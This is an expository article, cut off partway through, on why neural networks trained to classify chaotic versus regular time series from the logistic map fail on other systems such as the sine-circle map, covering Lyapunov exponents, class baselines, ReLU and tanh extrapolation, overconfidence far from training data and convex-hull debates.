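# Why neural classifiers trained on one system often fail on others, and where extrapolation breaks down

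## Classifying the behaviour of a system: the task and the terms

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Its builders usually test it on examples held back from training, where a good classifier often scores 95% or more. That score is a poor guide to how well it will do on data from elsewhere. A network that classifies chest X-rays well at one hospital can do worse at another, and a network that separates chaotic from regular behaviour in one equation can do no better on another equation than always giving the same answer. A system here is any source of data with its own rules, such as an equation, a heart or a hospital. The source system supplies the training data, and the target system is a different system that supplies the test data.

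This kind of failure is hard to study in hospitals, because the correct label may be in doubt and nobody controls how two sites differ. With systems defined by equations, researchers can generate as much data as they like, change one thing at a time and compute the correct label. Much of the best-controlled evidence therefore comes from networks that label time series (lists of successive values) as chaotic or regular.

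### The logistic map

A dynamical system is a rule that turns the present state of something into its next state. The usual small example is the logistic map:

x(n+1) = μ · x(n) · (1 − x(n))

Here x(n) is the size of an animal population in year n, as a share of the largest possible population. The factor x(n) stands for breeding and the factor 1 − x(n) for crowding. The number μ is a parameter, which stays fixed during one run but changes the behaviour when varied between runs. For μ between 0 and 4, the population stays between 0 and 1. An orbit is the list of values that the rule produces from a given starting point. The biologist Robert May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, made the map famous by showing that rules this simple can produce steady states, cycles and fluctuations that look random.

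*Classification of chaotic time series with deep learning* (Boullé, Dallas and colleagues, 2019), whose approach much later work followed, uses the logistic map with μ = 3.5, started at 0.5, as its example of a periodic series. The first step gives 3.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, and the second gives 3.5 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.383. The series continues 0.827, 0.501, 0.875, 0.383, and the same four values keep repeating.

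Their chaotic example has μ = 3.8. From the same start, the orbit runs 0.950, 0.181, 0.562, 0.935, 0.230, 0.673, 0.837, 0.519. The eighth value is close to the starting point, and a cycle seems about to form because the next four values, 0.949, 0.185, 0.573 and 0.930, nearly repeat the first four. But the orbit continues with 0.249, 0.710, 0.783 and 0.646, which drift away from the 0.230, 0.673, 0.837 and 0.519 of the first round, and no cycle appears.

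### Periodic, quasi-periodic and chaotic orbits

A periodic orbit repeats a finite list of values forever, as at μ = 3.5. A constant orbit is a periodic orbit with only one value in its list. Most orbits reach their cycle only after some irregular early steps, called the transient.

A quasi-periodic orbit is orderly but never exactly repeats, because it combines frequencies whose ratio is irrational. The simplest example is a point that moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step. It lands on a new spot each time, but two points moving this way always stay the same distance apart.

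Like a quasi-periodic orbit, a chaotic orbit stays bounded and never repeats, but its neighbours separate from it quickly. The numbers for μ = 3.8 show this. Each value depends only on the one before it, so the values from the eighth step on are the orbit of a second starting point, 0.519, which is 0.019 from the first. Eight steps later the gap between the two orbits is 0.127, and after ten it is 0.247. In *An Introduction to Quantum Chaos*, both types of orbit stay bounded and keep returning near their earlier positions, and they differ only in how fast neighbouring orbits separate, which is at most in proportion to time for quasi-periodic orbits and exponentially for chaotic ones. Orbits that are not chaotic, whether constant, periodic or quasi-periodic, are called "regular".

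The Lyapunov exponent measures the rate of separation. Suppose the rule is x(n+1) = f(x(n)), and two orbits lie a tiny distance d apart at the point x. One step later the distance is about |f′(x)| · d, where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. Over many steps the slopes multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the average growth rate is

λ = limit, as N grows, of (1/N) · [log|f′(x(0))| + log|f′(x(1))| + … + log|f′(x(N−1))|]

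A bounded orbit with a positive λ is chaotic. For the logistic map the slope is μ(1 − 2x). At μ = 3.5 the four values of the cycle have slopes of size 0.006, 2.63, 0.82 and 2.29. Their logarithms average −0.87, so a small gap shrinks on average to about 42% of its size at each step. At μ = 3.8 the exponent is about +0.43, and a small gap grows on average by about half at each step. Rotation on the circle has slope 1 everywhere, so its exponent is log 1 = 0. Because quasi-periodic orbits have an exponent of exactly zero, the numerical error present in any measurement can make the estimate positive or negative.

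Two labels are enough for the logistic map. In *Almost every real quadratic map is either regular or stochastic*, Lyubich proved that for almost every parameter value of the quadratic family, which includes the logistic map, the map either has a cycle that attracts nearly all orbits or spreads its orbits out with a positive exponent. The exceptional values have a total length of zero on the parameter axis. The logistic map has no quasi-periodic orbits, which matters a good deal when researchers use it as training data.

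### Training on computed labels

Barrio, Lozano and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Chaos Detection*, trained three designs of network on the logistic map. The simplest takes the 1,000 numbers of a series as input and passes them through three layers of 500 units to two outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. A last step turns the two outputs into probabilities of "regular" and "chaotic" that sum to 1. The weights, about a million of them, start at random values. The training program feeds in a batch of 128 labelled series and computes a loss, which is large when the network gave the correct label a low probability. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss and takes the next batch. The team went through its 4,000 training series up to 2,000 times and kept the version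 of the network with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

Training leads a network to use whatever property of the series lowers the loss, since the procedure does not specify slopes or exponents. Any property the network uses in this way is called a cue.

The labels come from the equation. Barrio and colleagues ran the map for 12,000 steps at each parameter value, discarded the first 1,000 as transient, and computed the exponent from the other 11,000. The network received only the last 1,000. In *How neural networks learn to classify chaotic time series* (Corbetta and de Jong, 2023), the network receives 500 steps, and the label is again computed from a far longer orbit. Some methods estimate the slopes from the data alone, but they need long series. Corbetta and de Jong chose 500 steps partly because these methods make errors at that length.

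This method cannot be used for a patient or for the climate. The formula requires the slope of the rule at every state, and nobody has written down the rule that a particular heart follows. Nobody can run the same heart for another 11,000 beats under unchanged conditions either. The label for a patient comes from a doctor's diagnosis, including any errors in it, and the climate has only one recorded history. Boullé and colleagues gave this as their reason for studying transfer, since a network could be trained on systems whose labels can be computed and then applied to systems whose labels cannot.

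Even computed labels are estimates. Golmakani, Koudjinan and colleagues (2020), in *Rigorous numerics for critical orbits in the quadratic family*, point out that the regular parameter values are dense, so a regular value lies between any two chaotic ones, and that no general procedure can decide whether a given value is chaotic. They cite an earlier computation that took a year of processor time and found almost five million regular intervals, with cycles up to about 30,000 steps long. A 1,000-step series from a cycle that long contains no repetition.

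Short runs can also lead to mislabelling. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) maps chaos in a small language model whose output returns as its input. Along one line of parameter settings, orbits can wander chaotically for a while before they settle. Of 235 settings on that line that looked chaotic after 400 measured steps, only 135 stayed chaotic. To guard against such errors, Barrio and colleagues call a logistic series chaotic only if its exponent exceeds 0.1. Boullé and colleagues found that using the exponent alone mislabelled some quasi-periodic series as chaotic, so for their discrete maps they also required a high Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly an orbit spreads over the values it visits.

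Barrio and colleagues found that their networks' mistakes on the logistic map cluster where the exponent is near zero, which is also where the labels are least certain. Doubtful labels may therefore explain why a classifier falls a percentage point or two short of perfect accuracy, but they are much too rare to explain the drops of thirty points or more that some networks show on a new system.

### How far the test data lie from the training data

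The easiest test uses new series from the source system, produced in the same way as the training series. Boullé and colleagues generated series at 5,000 parameter values, shuffled them, trained on two thirds and tested on the rest, so nearly every test value had training values close on both sides. Barrio and colleagues used the same grid of parameter values for training and testing but changed the starting point, from 0.5 and 0.9 in training to 0.8 in the test. They also removed near-duplicate series, which are common on this map. For example, every orbit with μ below 1 decays to zero, so a quarter of the grid yields practically the same series. This reduced the regular series generated for training from 21,791 to 6,402. Their networks then scored between 97.9% and 99.4% on the test set.

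Scores like these are no longer remarkable. *Minimum distance classification for nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) presents a method that uses no neural network. It fits one distance measure for regular series and another for chaotic series, then gives each new series the label with the smaller distance. It trained in less than ten seconds on a laptop and scored higher than most of the networks on the data of Barrio and colleagues.

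A harder test is to classify the same equation at parameter values not covered in training. Barrio and colleagues did this with the Lorenz system, three equations for a fluid heated from below, with parameters r, σ and b. They trained a classifier on two lines of parameter values, both with σ = 10 and r no higher than 300. They used it to classify a plane of values at r = 500, with σ up to 800 and b up to 100, and more than 98% of the classifications agreed with those based on the computed exponents. This is extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the region that the training data cover, whereas the shuffled test of Boullé and colleagues required interpolation, meaning prediction inside it.

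*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tests extrapolation to new parameter values with a transformer that forecasts instead of classifying. The network has only 8,304 weights and was trained to predict the next value of a logistic-map orbit from μ and the values so far. All the training orbits had μ between 2 and 3, where every orbit settles to a constant. When the researchers fed the network's predictions back in as inputs and raised μ towards 4, it reproduced the cycle's repeated doubling from 2 steps to 128, and then chaos. The parameter intervals between doublings shrank by a ratio of 4.6687, against a theoretical limit of 4.6692.

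The result does not extend to classifiers. The forecaster received μ as an input and had to learn the rule itself, which has the same algebraic form at every μ. Its training orbits started at random points and included their early steps, so they also covered states well away from the constant value they settled to. For a classifier trained on the same range of μ, the training data would have contained only one label.

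In a transfer test, the data come from a target system whose equation differs from that of the training system. Boullé and colleagues trained networks on the logistic map and tested them on the sine-circle map, which describes a point moving round a circle. More than one parameter value changes between training and test. The two maps may differ in the range of their values, the speed of their oscillations and the kinds of orbit they contain, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the effects of these differences.

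### Two ways in which a new system can differ

One kind of change affects the inputs. The series from the target system look different from anything in training (larger, slower, or centred on another value), although the same property marks chaos in both systems. A network may fail here because its weights were not trained on such inputs.

The other kind of change affects the relation between cue and label. In the logistic map, a series that never repeats is nearly always chaotic, so "does not repeat" is an excellent cue, and training does not lead the network to learn a better one. In a system with quasi-periodic orbits, many series never repeat but are regular. A network that relies on this cue will misclassify them as chaotic, even if they resemble its training data. A cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the target system is called a spurious cue. The definition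 of chaos is the same in both systems, so a network that estimated the Lyapunov exponent would classify both correctly. The network fails because it relies on a substitute for the exponent that works only in the first system.

Unfamiliar inputs and spurious cues need different fixes, so it matters which one causes a failure. Rescaling can make unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data, but it does not stop a classifier from relying on a spurious cue. Nor does more data from the source system, if the cue always goes with the label in that system.

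The commonest form of rescaling is min-max normalisation. If m is the smallest value in a series and M the largest, each value x becomes

(x − m) / (M − m)

so that every series runs from 0 to 1. The cycle at μ = 3.5 has m = 0.383 and M = 0.875, and its four values 0.501, 0.875, 0.383 and 0.827 become 0.24, 1, 0 and 0.90. The order and the proportions survive, while the original level and size of the oscillation disappear. Boullé and colleagues call this step crucial for the Lorenz system, whose three variables cover different ranges.

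Min-max scaling makes a small oscillation look as large as a big one, so the network can no longer use size as a cue, even where it would help. One extreme value in the transient can also squeeze the rest of the series into a narrow band. For a constant series, the maximum M equals the minimum m and the formula divides zero by zero, so Barrio and colleagues replace any constant variable with a random number between 0 and 1.

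### Reading an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of series that receive the correct label. Its meaning depends on how common each label is, because a program that always gives the most common label is right as often as that label occurs. The accuracy of such a program is the constant-guess baseline. Before Barrio and colleagues balanced their logistic-map data, the raw test data contained 10,896 regular and 1,104 chaotic series, so always answering "regular" would have scored 91%.

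The share of each class depends largely on which parameter values the experimenter chooses. When Corbetta and de Jong switched from evenly spaced values of μ to values packed more densely around the onset of chaos near 3.57, the chaotic share rose from 27% to 46%.

| Data set | Chaotic share | Constant guess | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, Barrio and colleagues, before balancing | 9% | regular | 91% |
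| Logistic map, Boullé and colleagues | 24% | regular | 76% |
| Logistic map, Corbetta and de Jong, even spacing | 27% | regular | 73% |
| Logistic map, Corbetta and de Jong, denser near the onset of chaos | 46% | regular | 54% |
| Sine-circle map, Boullé and colleagues | 35% | regular | 65% |
| Lorenz system, Boullé and colleagues | two thirds | chaotic | 67% |

A score of 80% is therefore a failure on the first of these data sets and a fair result on the fourth. Similarly, how good a result the 98% that Barrio and colleagues obtained at r = 500 is depends on how much of that plane is regular.

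Reporting accuracy separately for each class removes most of the ambiguity. A classifier that always guesses the same class gets 100% on that class and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 50% whatever the shares of the classes. On the balanced logistic-map test, the simplest network of Barrio and colleagues scored 99.9% on regular series and 95.9% on chaotic ones. Its overall accuracy of 97.9% hides this lean towards "regular". Boullé and colleagues also computed balanced accuracy but printed only plain accuracy, saying that the other measures did not change their findings. Their transfer scores therefore have to be compared with the baselines in the table.

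## A curve learned on one interval and tested outside it

When a network has one input and one output, the function it has learned is a single curve, and a graph shows where it goes wrong. With 1,000 inputs, the function can't be drawn. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a one-input network to reproduce sin(x) for x between −π and π, one full wave. It had five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 units each. The units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The network's error was 0.3% inside the interval and 155.9% on the next full wave, from π to 3π.

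These percentages are the average size of the error divided by the average size of the sine. A program that always answers zero would score 100%, and the network did worse. A flat line at 1 or −1 would score 157%. Outside the interval, the network's curve was smooth and eventually level, and its error is about what a curve that levels off near a peak or trough would produce.

The team then gave an identical network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. Its error was 0.3% both inside and outside the training interval. The point x = 3π/2 lies outside the interval, but its sine and cosine are −1 and 0, the same as those of −π/2, which lies inside. Every point in the second wave matches a point in the first in this way, so the new inputs turn extrapolation into interpolation. One of the two inputs is also the sine that the network has to predict. The fix works because the researchers knew that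 the curve repeats and how long one wave is.

### Several curves that fit the same data

The data from one wave do not show that the curve repeats. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

stays within 1.1% of the sine between −π and π. At 3π the sine is back at 0 and the polynomial has reached about 796. A simpler pair is x² and 4^(x−1). Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and in between they differ by at most 0.26. At x = 10 one is 100 and the other 262,144. When Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on noisy samples of x² between 1 and 2, its error was 1.2% there and 85.1% between 2 and 10.

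They also proved a limit on what any method can do with noisy data. Suppose two candidate curves differ by ε (root-mean-square) over the training interval, and each of n measurements carries random noise of typical size σ. No procedure that uses only these measurements can identify the right curve, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above Φ(ε√n / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 measurements, the limit is Φ(0.25) = 0.60, hardly better than tossing a coin. A 95% chance needs at least 4,300 measurements. Holding back data for validation does not help, because the held-back points come from the same interval. Measurements just outside the interval can separate the two curves once they have moved apart.

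This limit does not explain the failure on the sine, because those data had no noise and the two curves were distinguishable in principle. In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) trained ten networks on the same noise-free data, varying only the random starting weights, and repeated this for three widths of the training interval. At each width, the ten curves agreed inside the interval and tended to separate outside it. The networks are non-identifiable, meaning the data do not single out one of them. Where ten networks with equally good training scores give ten different values, at most one value is right, and the scores give no reason to prefer any of them. Networks that differ only in their starting weights can also disagree about a new system, as the section on frog hearts describes.

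A model can fail to extrapolate even when the data determine its parameters uniquely. A straight line fitted to points on a parabola has exactly one best slope and intercept, but it is still the wrong curve. Rowan concludes that a model extrapolates only if its mathematical form can reproduce the process behind the data and the data also determine its parameters.

Pretraining can bias a network toward one way of continuing a curve. Aguilar and colleagues tested TimesFM, a forecasting network pretrained on a large collection of time series. Given one wave of the sine, it continued the curve with an error of 8.9%. It also continued values from the polynomial as a wave, with an error of 99.8% against the polynomial. TabPFN, a network pretrained for tabular data, had an error of 226.2% on the sine when its input was x and 0.1% when its inputs were sin x and cos x, with the same weights both times.

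### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

The networks of Barrio and colleagues use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace a negative total with zero. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 ReLUs to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The network fitted the parabola closely on that interval, but beyond x = 3 it roughly followed the straight line 6x − 9, which is tangent to the parabola at x = 3. That line's error is (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10.

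Three ReLU units are enough to show why. Take the network

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

Each unit is zero up to its breakpoint (0, 1 or 2) and a rising straight line after it. Between 0 and 1 only one unit is active and the slope is 1. Between 1 and 2 a second unit raises the slope to 3, and beyond 2 the third raises it to 5. No unit has a breakpoint above 2, so the output is 5x − 6 for every larger x.

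| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 24 | 44 |
| x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 100 |

The argument holds for any ReLU network. A unit that computes max(0, wx + b) has its breakpoint at x = −b/w, and a sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the output can bend only at a breakpoint. Extra layers add only a finite number of breakpoints, so the output is a straight line beyond the last one. With many inputs, the output also eventually becomes a straight line along any straight path away from the origin.

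Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of trained ReLU networks in practice follow nearly straight lines outside the training range, even though the last breakpoint might lie far beyond the data. When they fitted straight lines to these predictions, the lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the slope in any direction approaches a fixed value, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but the experiments covered networks of ordinary size and various depths.

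Training places the breakpoints where they lower the loss, which is measured only where there are data. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with networks of 12 hidden units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the breakpoints to better places inside the interval.

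A ReLU network extrapolates correctly if the true function also continues as a straight line. For the absolute value |x|, which is two straight lines that meet at 0, Rocha and colleagues report essentially zero error outside the interval if the interval contains the corner. If the function is a sawtooth with fifty teeth and the data cover three of them, the network will fail to reproduce the other forty-seven.

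With several inputs, a ReLU network may extrapolate even a linear function badly. Xu and colleagues proved that the network learns such a function correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments the error was much larger when one input was constant throughout training, or when some inputs were always negative. They give the example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. Some combinations of features are then missing, so the data do not determine how the network handles them, which is one way spurious cues arise.

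Networks of tanh units fail differently. They level off, because each unit's output approaches −1 or 1 as its input grows in magnitude. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that networks of tanh or sigmoid units approach a constant exponentially fast on either side of the training interval. The rate depends on the weights, so the proof does not establish how soon the levelling begins. Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network for x² levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other, above the parabola's value of 9 where the data end.

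Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network fitted to a parabola grows in both directions. The GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in language models, is flat on one side and rises on the other, but fitting a parabola requires units that rise in each direction. At x = 200 their network gave about 1,100, while x² is 40,000.

Choosing an activation function is in effect an assumption about how the target function continues outside the training interval. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate well when the target is a tanh curve and the training range is wide enough, but not on the other targets they tested. Dakhmouche and Gorji combined sigmoid sub-networks of different depths. This reduced the mean squared error outside the interval from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve, which a plain sigmoid network had continued almost perfectly.

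### Confidence far from the data

A classifier only has to get the label right, so it can succeed where a fitted curve is far off. If the label is "x² is greater than 4", the line 6x − 9 gives the right label for every x above 3, however far it falls below the parabola. If the label is "sin x is positive", a ReLU network eventually fails, because the label changes at every multiple of π and the network's answer can change only a limited number of times. A classifier can therefore be right or wrong far from its training data. The probability a ReLU classifier gives its predicted label usually rises there, when ideally it would fall as a warning.

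A classifier's outputs, before the last step turns them into probabilities, are its logits. With two classes, only the gap between them matters, and the probability of the class with the larger logit is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Suppose that beyond the last breakpoint the gap is 2x − 1. At x = 1 the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73. At x = 3 the gap is 5 and the probability is 0.993, and at x = 10 the probability is about six parts in a billion below 1. If all the training data lay below x = 1, the classifier gives a higher probability at x = 3 than it gave any training example of that class. The gap measures how far the input lies past the boundary between the classes, not whether any training data were nearby.

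Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in general in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. If you multiply almost any input by a larger and larger number, the probability of one class tends to 1. The only condition is that no two logits have exactly the same slopes in the outermost regions, which holds for practically any trained network.

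Dividing all logits by a constant, the temperature, is a common way to reduce a classifier's overconfidence. In the example, a temperature of 10 lowers the probability at x = 3 to 0.62, but the probability is back at 0.997 by x = 30. Hein and colleagues concluded that no adjustment of the outputs can solve the problem, so the network or its training has to change. They proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, give every class about the same probability far from the data. For ordinary image networks, they added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. This lowered confidence on the noise and also on unrelated images.

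The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values and min-max normalised series lie between 0 and 1, so a chaos classifier with normalised inputs never receives the extreme inputs the theorem describes. For the same reason, a parameter value beyond the training range, such as Barrio and colleagues' r = 500, need not push the network's input outside the range it was trained on. The section on the standard map covers such tests.

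Not all networks become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight data sets with high-dimensional inputs, in which predictions drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was the one that gives the lowest average loss on the training data, which for a classifier means the class frequencies. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to layers that rescale a network's internal values and to the large number of inputs. They limit their own claim of unbounded error to networks without such layers and with unbounded outputs. A tanh classifier's logits level off, so its probability settles at a fixed value, which may be high or low.

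### A parity classifier on larger integers

An integer is odd if its last binary digit is 1, so telling odd from even doesn't require machine learning. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (Mutlu, 2025, revised September 2026) uses the task because the right answer is never in doubt. Its classifier, which is not a neural network, writes the integer as 32 binary digits and treats them as a signal, which a wavelet transform splits into one coarse and three finer components. The classifier averages the size of the coefficients in each component and sorts these averages into two clusters. Each cluster's score is the share of odd integers among its training members, and the classifier answers "odd" if the average score is above one half.

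Mutlu calibrated it on 8,000 integers between 0 and 10,000. It scored 84.3% on held-out integers from the same range, and its accuracy then fell as the integers got larger.

| Integers tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 (held out) | 84.3% |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 80.0% |
| 20,001 to 50,000 | 71.5% |
| 50,001 to 100,000 | 66.3% |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 59.7% |

In the last range the classifier scored 59.7%, compared with 50% for a constant guess, since half of all integers are odd. Almost all of its errors were on even integers. It called 360,567 of the 450,000 even integers odd, but only 2,217 of the 450,000 odd integers even, so it was right on about 20% of the even integers and 99.5% of the odd ones. It answered "odd" nine times out of ten, which is close to a constant guess.

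Larger integers are not harder to classify, since a new classifier that Mutlu calibrated on integers with 20 binary digits (524,288 to 1,048,575) scored 79.3% on others of that length. The original training data contained only numbers up to 10,000, which need at most 14 binary digits, so the first 18 of the 32 digits were always 0. Larger integers have 1s in some of those places, which changes the averages. The lopsided errors suggest that the new averages mostly fall on the "odd" side of a dividing line that suited the smaller numbers, though Mutlu shows only that the clusters shift.

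More data from the original kind of range would probably not have helped. On integers up to 100,000, increasing the training set from 500 to 80,000 examples raised accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.7%.

### Whether high-dimensional test data lie inside the training data

When a model has many inputs, the usual border between interpolation and extrapolation is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. With one input, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest.

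Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition practically all modern networks extrapolate. They rely on a theorem that, for points spread evenly in a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of the others only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100 this is about 11 trillion points. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so the formula is only a guide for any particular d. For a series of 1,000 values it gives a 148-digit number, while Barrio and colleagues had 4,000 training series.

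Pictures are not spread evenly in a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also passed ImageNet photographs through a trained network. They took some of the 512 numbers that its last hidden layer produces and measured how many test photographs fell inside the convex hull of the training photographs. The share was 90% with 10 of the numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Since such networks classify new photographs very well, the researchers conclude that falling outside the hull is not a sign of poor performance.

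Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) lay outside the convex hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10 this was still true in a layer with only 64 dimensions. But the images were not far outside. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units from the hull, less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training images. Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes this moderate extrapolation from leaving the scope of the data altogether, as when a classifier trained on shoes receives scans of livers.

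Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that this earlier work measured the hull in the wrong space. For example, two units might respond to the same quantity, each most strongly at a different value. As the quantity changes, their responses trace a curve in a plane. The hull of two training points on that curve is the straight segment between them. Because the curve bends away from that segment, every point on the curve between the two training points lies outside the hull. Measured along the quantity itself, however, all those points lie between the two training points.

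Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such underlying quantities in a real network using an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the 128 activities of the last hidden layer into a few numbers and rebuilds the activities from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to maintain accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images in this compressed space.

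The two results do not contradict each other, because Yousefzadeh used the 64 numbers directly, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a low-dimensional curved surface inside a similar layer. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right and expects networks to fail once the data leave that surface. The chaos data are ambiguous in the same way. The shuffled test of Boullé and colleagues was interpolation in terms of μ, but the chaotic test series, treated as lists of numbers, almost certainly lay outside the hull.

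Whether an image lies inside the hull only weakly predicts failure in either space. Almost all test images lie outside it in 1,000 dimensions and inside it in four or eight, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. Bonnasse-Gahot could compare images inside and outside the hull only with 16 compressed dimensions, where about half of the test images were inside. There, distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better than being inside the hull did. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were misclassified more often, and images just outside it but close to one were usually classified correctly. The effect of being inside the hull was inconsistent across the networks he tested.

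Freeborn cites an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus that shows the same weakness with a straight line. Marcus trained a network on f(x) = x using only even numbers. It worked for other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, although every odd number lies between two even ones. In binary, however, all even numbers end in 0, so a number ending in 1 lies outside the training data. Whether a test counts as interpolation therefore depends on how the experimenter writes the input.

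Distance has the same problem. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, measure distance in a way that depends on the network. They count two inputs as similar if a small change in the weights would affect the network's outputs for both in the same way. In one test, points of one class lay on a circle and points of the other filled a disk just inside it. A point's 100 nearest neighbours in the plane came from both classes, but after training, its 100 most similar points by this measure mostly shared its label. They also trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on printed ones. It did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8 but poorly on 6, 7 and 9, and accuracy was higher where the printed digits were more similar to the handwritten ones. The test used only ten printed images per digit, so this result is suggestive at best.

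The distance from a test point to the training data, however measured, doesn't account for how the true function continues outside that data. If one ReLU network is trained on |x| and another on x², both between −3 and 3, then x = 10 is equally far from the training data for both. At that point, the network trained on |x| is right, while the one trained on x² is off by about 49.

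## Five networks trained on the logistic map and tested on the sine-circle map

Boullé and colleagues trained five networks on series from the logistic map and used them to classify series from the sine-circle map. This changed the rule behind the data as well as the inputs, whereas the examples of curves and integers changed only the inputs. One network classified 89.8% of the new series correctly. The other four did no better than a program that always answers "regular".

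### The sine-circle map

The sine-circle map moves a point round a circle with a circumference of 1:

θ(n+1) = θ(n) + Ω − (μ/2π) · sin(2πθ(n)), dropping any whole turns

Here θ(n) is the point's position after n steps, between 0 and 1. Ω is the basic step, and μ controls how much the step depends on the position. The team fixed Ω at 0.606661, started every orbit at 0.5 and varied μ from 0 to 5. With μ = 2.1, the sine term is zero at the start, so the first step leads to 1.1067, or 0.1067 after subtracting the whole turn. The second step leads to 0.1067 + 0.6067 − 0.3342 × 0.6211, or about 0.506. The orbit is periodic at this value of μ and chaotic at 2.3.

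The slope of the sine-circle map is 1 − μ · cos(2πθ). When μ is below 1, the slope is positive everywhere, so points keep their order around the circle and the map cannot fold it. Chaos in a bounded space needs folding, so every orbit is periodic or quasi-periodic when μ is below 1. Corbetta and de Jong note that chaos begins right after μ = 1 for this Ω.

Both maps produce values between 0 and 1, so a difference in range cannot explain why a network fails on the sine-circle map. The values can still differ in average and spread.

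### Data and labels

For each map, the team computed series of 1,000 steps at 5,000 evenly spaced values of μ. They trained the networks only on logistic series and kept the sine-circle series for the transfer test.

A series counts as chaotic if its Lyapunov exponent is positive and its Shannon entropy is above 0.75. The entropy is

S = −(1/log N) · [sum over all states r of p(r) · log p(r)]

where p(r) is the share of the N values that equal r. A constant series has entropy 0, and a series that never repeats a value has entropy 1. A cycle of four values, observed for 1,000 steps, has entropy log 4 / log 1000 = 0.20, and a cycle needs about 178 values to reach 0.75. The threshold therefore stops a short cycle from counting as chaotic because of a numerical error in its exponent. The team added it to catch quasi-periodic series, but these never repeat either, so the formula taken literally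 gives them an entropy of 1 as well. How many the rule catches depends on how coarsely the team rounded the values, which the paper does not state.

By this rule, 35% of the sine-circle series are chaotic. Corbetta and de Jong used the same Ω and the same range of μ but relied on the exponent alone, and counted 41% of their series as chaotic. Always guessing "not chaotic" would therefore be 65% accurate with the first set of labels and 59% accurate with the second.

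The paper gives the range of μ as 0 to 5 for the logistic map too. This is probably a mistake, because orbits that start at 0.5 diverge to minus infinity when μ is above 4. In a July 2019 draft, Boullé and colleagues plotted the exponent and the entropy from 2.5 to 4, which fits the 24% chaotic share of the logistic series much better. In the raw data of Barrio and colleagues, the chaotic values of μ between 0 and 4 cover a total length of 0.37, which is about a quarter of the interval from 2.5 to 4 but only 7% of the interval from 0 to 5.

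### The five designs

Two of the networks are fully connected, meaning every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The shallow network has one hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units. The multilayer perceptron has three layers of 500 ReLUs, like the simplest network of Barrio and colleagues.

The other three networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a short list of weights, called a kernel, along the series and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a new series, called a channel, and a layer usually has many channels, each with its own kernel. Because the weights are the same at every position, the layer responds to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs.

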